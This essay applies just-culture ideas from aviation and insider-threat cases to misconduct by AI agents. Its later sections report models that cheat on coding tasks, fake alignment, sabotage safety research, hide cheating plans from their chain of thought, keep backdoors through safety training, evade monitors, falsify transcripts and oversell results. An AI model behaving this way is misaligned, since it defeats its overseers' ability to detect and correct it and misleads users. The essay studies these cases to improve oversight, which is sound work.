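People in Teixeira's unit tolerated violations partly because they expected the response to a report to be harsh. With the invented figures above, colleagues who assumed that a rule-breaker was harmless would be right 500 times in 501. Each of them could reasonably have thought that reporting a curious young airman would ruin his career needlessly. Decent colleagues will hesitate to report someone unless a report does very little harm to an innocent person.

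The Air Force's decision to discipline 15 people could both encourage and discourage reporting. Other airmen now know that the Air Force punishes silence, which gives them a reason to report a concern on the first day. But someone who has already kept quiet for a month has a new reason to stay quiet. An organisation can reduce this problem by promising to treat a late report much more leniently than a failure to report.

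Organisations avoid embarrassment too. The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation* reports that the Air Force finished its inquiry in August 2023 but told Congress only in December, after learning that the Washington Post was about to publish a series on the leaks.

Harsh treatment also falls on innocent people, as it did on Brian Kelley and Steven Hatfill. Their colleagues could see what happened to them and may have been less willing to mention anyone else to investigators.

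In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) gives several reasons why people in dangerous industries don't report mistakes, including the extra work, doubts that managers will act, a natural wish to forget and, above all, a lack of trust. He quotes Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who ran aviation reporting schemes and warned that disciplining just one person over a report could stop others from reporting.

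In the 1990s some organisations promised not to blame anyone. James Reason thought this went too far, because a few acts deserve severe punishment and employees would not take a blanket amnesty seriously. In his foreword to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international aviation safety network, he adds that organisations with no-blame policies failed to confront people who repeatedly and wilfully behaved dangerously, and that managers had no way to distinguish those people from the rest.

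### How just culture separates error from recklessness

Reason's alternative was a just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes and punishes those who commit reckless or deliberate violations. In the same foreword, he writes that aviation organisations using this approach seemed to judge only about 10 percent of the actions behind bad events culpable. That figure is his impression, not a survey result. It also comes from accidents, where hardly anyone wants a bad outcome, so investigators can learn little from it about thefts of secrets.

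Investigators apply the test as a series of questions. They first ask whether the person intended both the act and its consequences. If so, the act may be a crime, and under Vietnam Airlines' guidance, people outside the company should deal with it. They then ask about alcohol and drugs, and whether the person knowingly broke a rule.

A knowing violation isn't necessarily reckless. Investigators have to check whether the rule was available, understandable and workable, because people often break rules that would stop them doing their jobs. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, Finland's transport agency, distinguishes a "system induced violation" from a possibly reckless one. In the substitution test, investigators consider whether another person with the same motivation, skill and qualifications would have done the same thing in the same circumstances.

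Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk without a good reason. A nurse who skips a check because everyone on the ward does, and who thinks skipping it is harmless, has broken a rule knowingly but not recklessly. *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, calls this at-risk behaviour and argues that most knowing violations are probably of this kind. Ding's former intern, who scanned his badge for him as a favour, may well fit this category. Teixeira does not, because he continued after his supervisors had ordered him to stop.

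The substitution test works less well when the person may be lying. Hanssen had an innocent explanation for breaking into the computer and another for his password-breaking program, and a manager who believed them might have excused him both times. Investigators need to check a person's explanation against records before applying the test. The test also excuses almost anyone in a unit where violations have become normal, because most of their colleagues would have done the same. That is fair to the individual, but the unit's managers should then have to answer for the violations.

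Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and airline pilot, questions whether anyone can draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable acts. His chapter *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* gives the usual argument for such a line, that without it "anything goes" and people have no reason to be careful or to report. Dekker objects that whoever draws the line may be a manager who helped create the conditions for the mistake. He would rather ask who suffered harm, what they need and who is responsible for providing it.

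This works well with colleagues who failed to report something, because it gives them a part in repairing the damage. It is much less useful against someone who plans to do it again. A company can remove that person's access immediately and judge blame later, when it knows more.

### What pilots report when they feel safe

NASA collects confidential reports from American pilots through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, doesn't collect the reports. A pilot who breaks an aviation rule and reports it within 10 days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The violation must be inadvertent and the pilot's first in five years, and it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. According to Reason, the system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s.

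British Airways promised its staff that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident unless they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent employee would take. Reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. The number the airline classed as severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995.

Immunity can't explain all of the growth in reports, because air traffic was also growing and pilots were getting to know the schemes. The decline in serious cases at British Airways is more encouraging, since more reporting alone would have pushed that number up. But the airline rated its own incidents and made other changes in those years. The comparison is clearer in Denmark, which in 2001 made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and protected those who reported. The number of reports reportedly rose from 15 in a year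 to 980, but the duty to report may have contributed as much to that increase as the protection did.

Pilots want safe aircraft because they are on board. Spies have no similar interest in good security, so a promise of leniency is unlikely to make them report themselves. Confidential reporting is useful in insider cases because the people around the culprit can use it, such as the airmen who saw Teixeira reading intelligence.

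Aviation schemes also remove names from the reports, which would be a mistake in a security scheme because investigators need to see when three people have independently raised concerns about the same colleague. Investigators can keep the reporters' names secret and still record the name of the person they reported.

British Airways also scans flight recorders for events outside safe limits, which doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report them. In serious cases, a union representative talks to the crew without identifying them to managers. Of all these schemes, this one is the most like reading an AI agent's transcripts.

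### What replaces punishment for an AI agent

A company can restrict an AI agent's access, retrain the model or retire it, but it can't fine or imprison it. Restricting access works much as it does with an employee. Retiring a model is harder, as OpenAI discovered when it had to track down every saved version. Neither is likely to deter other agents, which won't know what happened unless they learn of it through their training or instructions.

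Parts of the just culture test work better on agents than on people. The substitution test is a thought experiment for people, but investigators can run it on agents by putting a different model in the same situation and counting how often it does the same thing. Anthropic's simulated exercises tempted other models too, but that doesn't excuse Mythos 5's much higher rate of severely harmful actions. It also makes sense to ask whether the rules were workable, since an agent may have no working command for quitting an impossible task.

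Letting a violation pass is particularly dangerous during training, because rewarding one kind of misconduct can encourage others. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It then tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to share its developer's aims, though nobody had trained it to do either.

Such conduct can also reach later models, because developers often build a new model from an older one's weights or train it on an older one's output. Other researchers found in 2025 that a model could pick up a second model's preferences by training only on lists of numbers the second model had written, if both started from the same base model. Deleting the transcripts that openly show misconduct may therefore not be enough to keep it from spreading to later models.

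When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, it still cheated, but most of its other misconduct disappeared. They think it no longer associated cheating with being the kind of model that breaks rules. If that is right, a rule that the developer states but doesn't enforce in training could be worse than no rule. Developers should fix tasks that reward cheating, and until then they should avoid rewarding a model for breaking an explicit prohibition.

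### How correction can teach concealment

Suppose a model cheats in 100 training runs and a monitor catches 60 of them. Training penalises those 60 and rewards the other 40, so the model learns to cheat in the ways the monitor missed. The model doesn't need to fear punishment for this to happen. Catching more of the cheating helps, but as long as some of it succeeds, training still favours the kind that is hardest to detect.

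In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about plans to cheat in its chain of thought. The model cheated somewhat less at first, but with further training it kept cheating and left the plans out. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers deliberately gave a model a harmful habit that appeared only in response to a trigger, then tried to train the habit away. The model got better at recognising the real trigger, so it behaved well in their tests but kept the habit. In Anthropic's study of cheating, standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but the model still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

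These experiments gave models bad habits or unusual opportunities to misbehave, so they don't show how often correction in normal development teaches models to hide misconduct. They are still a good reason to be cautious when detected misconduct falls, especially if the developer used the same detector in training.

Developers can keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the results. If the training monitor detects less cheating but the separate one doesn't, the model has probably learned to hide it. Similarly, pilots report safety problems to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration because information is more reliable when it doesn't lead directly to a penalty.

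The chain of thought deserves special protection. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that leading models in early 2026 still depended on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. A METR researcher who spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A company that trains its models to write only innocent-looking reasoning would lose this way of catching misbehavior.

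### How METR grades misconduct

Companies can't investigate every violation in depth. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an evaluation of 8,600 transcripts of coding agents at work. In a public set of sessions, 1.9 percent contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8 percent a severe case of an agent overselling its results. At the first rate, a company that runs 10,000 sessions a day would have 190 severe cases daily.

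METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* offers a way to rank violations. By June 2026 it listed 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR grades each for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within their task's limits, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

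Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript. But a month later, agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts. Companies therefore shouldn't assume that misconduct will be limited to the kinds METR had seen.

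The catalogue also can't show which company's models behave worst. Almost half of the incidents come from Anthropic's publications, which may reflect its openness as much as its models' conduct. METR had Claude Opus 4.7 place the incidents within each tier, although seven of them involved Opus 4.7. A model from another developer should at least have placed those seven.

METR's scales measure severity and don't prescribe responses, but a company could use them in a simple scheme like this one.

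| What the agent did | Left its actions visible | Hid or misreported its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed close to its task | Record the case and correct the task or instructions | Look for the same deception in the model's other transcripts, and have a different model review its work |
| Crossed a security boundary | Stop the run, cut off access and tell anyone affected | Also suspend related versions of the model, preserve all the records and bring in outside investigators |

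Deception calls for a stronger response even when the harm is small, because it casts doubt on the rest of the evidence. A coding agent that invents a test result may have done little damage, but its developer must now check its other results before relying on them. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to reserve deep investigations for the worst incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review them.

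A company that grades incidents one at a time can still miss a pattern. The first note an OpenAI agent left for others in Artifactory would have scored low on both scales, and so would many of the later notes. The company should therefore grade minor cases as more serious when they recur, just as three different security violations by one employee deserve more attention than one.

### Whether an agent can be disloyal

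METR found that agents routinely overreached or deceived people to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that breaks into a company's systems to pass its developer's test looks more like an overzealous employee than like Hanssen, who secretly worked for another country.

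The comparison understates the wrongdoing of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They knew that the company was off limits, and most were trying to learn how to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI had set the test to find out what its models could do, so faking a pass would have defeated the test's purpose. An engineer who falsifies a safety test to please the boss is disloyal in the ordinary sense, even if they want the company to succeed. What these agents did was disloyal in the same sense.

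The label "disloyal" fits some other cases badly. Claude Opus 4.7 was negligent in assuming that it had permission to attack a real company. Mythos 5 was reckless, but the evidence about what it believed is too mixed to say that it knowingly acted against its developer. Calling either model disloyal would assume such knowledge before investigators had established it.

People can also read too much into what agents fail to do. Platformer described a "near-total aversion" among the Hugging Face agents to alerting a human, but at least one agent considered doing so and thought there was nobody to tell. The other agents' silence isn't evidence that they had decided to protect one another.

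When the culprit is a spy, investigators look for payments, contacts and other secrets that a foreign government would want. When it is an AI agent that breaks rules to finish its work, they should look for other tasks that are impossible or badly scored, because any model that has learned the same habit is likely to misbehave there too. They also have to examine the developer's role. The Soviet Union paid Hanssen to betray the FBI, whereas an agent that learns in training that cheating earns full marks is being rewarded by its own developer.
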